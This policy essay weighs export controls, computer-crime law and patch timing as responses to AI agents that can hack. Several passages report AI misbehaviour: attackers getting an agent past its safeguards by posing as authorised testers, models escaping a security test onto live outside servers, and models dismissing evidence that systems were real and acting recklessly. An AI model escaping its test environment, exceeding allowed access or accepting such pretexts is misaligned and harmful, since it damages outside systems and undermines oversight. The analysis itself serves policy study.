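An AI agent can run programs and use networks as well as write answers. If a user told one to break into a company's systems, it could find the flaw, write the exploit and use it without showing him the code. No document would have to cross a border, and a filter that checks only the final answer might miss the exploit, because that answer could simply say that the task is done.

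In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that it attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-backed group. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy In Focus, reports that the group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 companies and government bodies. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, with people stepping in only four to six times in each cycle. The group got past the agent's safeguards by posing as a security firm doing authorised tests.

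According to the article, no export rule could have prevented this, because an authorised test and an attack look the same in a prompt. That may be true of a single prompt, but it is less convincing for a whole campaign in which one customer targets dozens of unrelated organisations, and Anthropic did eventually detect this one.

Computer-crime law suits these cases better than export law. The main federal hacking statute generally punishes people who intentionally access a computer without permission, so prosecutors don't have to classify the exploit or show that anyone sent it abroad. They may also have better evidence, since both the victim and the AI company can have records of what the agent did. The law is much less useful against a foreign intelligence service, whose staff are unlikely to appear in an American court.

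Enforcement also works badly when nobody meant to break in. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped from an internal cybersecurity test by chaining several previously unknown flaws, and had run commands on the live servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic's September assessment, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, covers four comparable cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Their instructions described a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found that the models had dismissed evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, though they had not tried to hide what they did.

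A model can't be a defendant, and a company that makes a configuration mistake hasn't intentionally broken into anything. The victim might sue for negligence instead. The four output categories don't help much either, because the harm came from the models' actions rather than from anything a person received.

Developers can reduce this risk by restricting what an agent may connect to and by requiring a person's approval before it accesses a new machine. Restricting connections is in one respect easier than filtering answers, because a simple program can check whether an address is on an approved list, while deciding whether code is dangerous takes judgement. But these restrictions depend on whoever runs the agent choosing to use them, and an attacker with a downloaded model will leave them out.

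### What export controls can still reach

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. He thinks export controls can still work after that, but "only at the right chokepoints", the places where a government can still block something that users or developers need. R Street is stricter and thinks export controls can work only where those chokepoints are physical.

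Advanced chips meet even R Street's test. The November 2026 rule restricts data centres that serve Chinese companies and requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, five more countries where BIS sees a risk of diversion. Morrison Foerster notes an exclusion for qualifying American-owned customers. Thailand's inclusion fits the White House's allegation that Moonshot used export-controlled Nvidia servers there.

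Chip controls can slow the training of the next open model and make it more expensive to run thousands of agents at once, but they can't do much about a single exploit. An attacker who can attempt a 32-step intrusion for $46 doesn't need a data centre, and Hedlin notes that some open-weight models run on a personal device.

Companies that host models are another possible chokepoint, although not a physical one. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes Chinese developers as giving weights away to sell the technology around them. A government can regulate those paid services if they operate on its territory. Stout goes further and argues that policy should mainly target the companies that provide access, because they can prevent misuse most cheaply. His argument is strong for hosted models, where the Anthropic accounts show that detection is possible, but it doesn't help against someone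 running a model at home.

All these controls work before the output exists. Once the engineer has the exploit file, the remaining points of control are the people she might send it to and the machines it might attack.

### When delay helps defenders

Even critics tend to concede that export controls can gain time. Stout does, and so does Just Security in an article arguing that such controls can no longer determine who leads in AI. Krikorian agrees that an export control can provide "friction and time", but adds that "friction is not safety". The value of that time depends on what defenders do with it.

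In another invented example, attackers have a working exploit for the compression library on day 10, and most owners have installed the patch by day 25, so the library's users are exposed for 15 days. If a control keeps the exploit from attackers until day 30, users aren't exposed. If owners take until day 90 to install the patch, the same control only cuts the exposure from 80 days to 60. And if the control also takes the model away from the maintainer, delaying the patch so that owners install it by day 45 instead of day 25, users are exposed for 15 days, the same as with no control.

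The June order came close to that last case. More than 80 security leaders called it reckless, partly because it took tools away from defenders, according to Krikorian. The limited release of Mythos Preview in April avoided that problem. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders with access to the best closed systems.

Defenders must also be able to repair the flaws they find. By late May, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects, and maintainers had patched 97, about 6%. Krikorian, who gives these figures, concludes that people who can sort and repair flaws are the scarce resource. Some of the reports were presumably too recent for a patch, and most did not include a working exploit. But a lead of four to seven months won't be enough if volunteers are still working through the reports when it ends. Funding maintainers could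 make the same lead far more useful.

Delay works best when defenders know about the flaw, the software updates itself, and attackers have no equally good model. It works badly for old hospital equipment that nobody updates. It does nothing about a flaw that only the attacker has found, because no one is using the time to fix it.

A control can also shorten its own useful life by prompting its targets to develop the restricted technology themselves. Stout cites research by Ernest Liu and colleagues on a 2007 American rule that restricted exports to China. The rule reduced imports of the targeted goods in the short term, but the affected Chinese firms and their suppliers then spent more on research and filed more patents in the same technologies. A restriction that lasts a few weeks, while a maintainer finishes a patch, gives competitors much less time and reason to respond this way than one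 meant to last for years.
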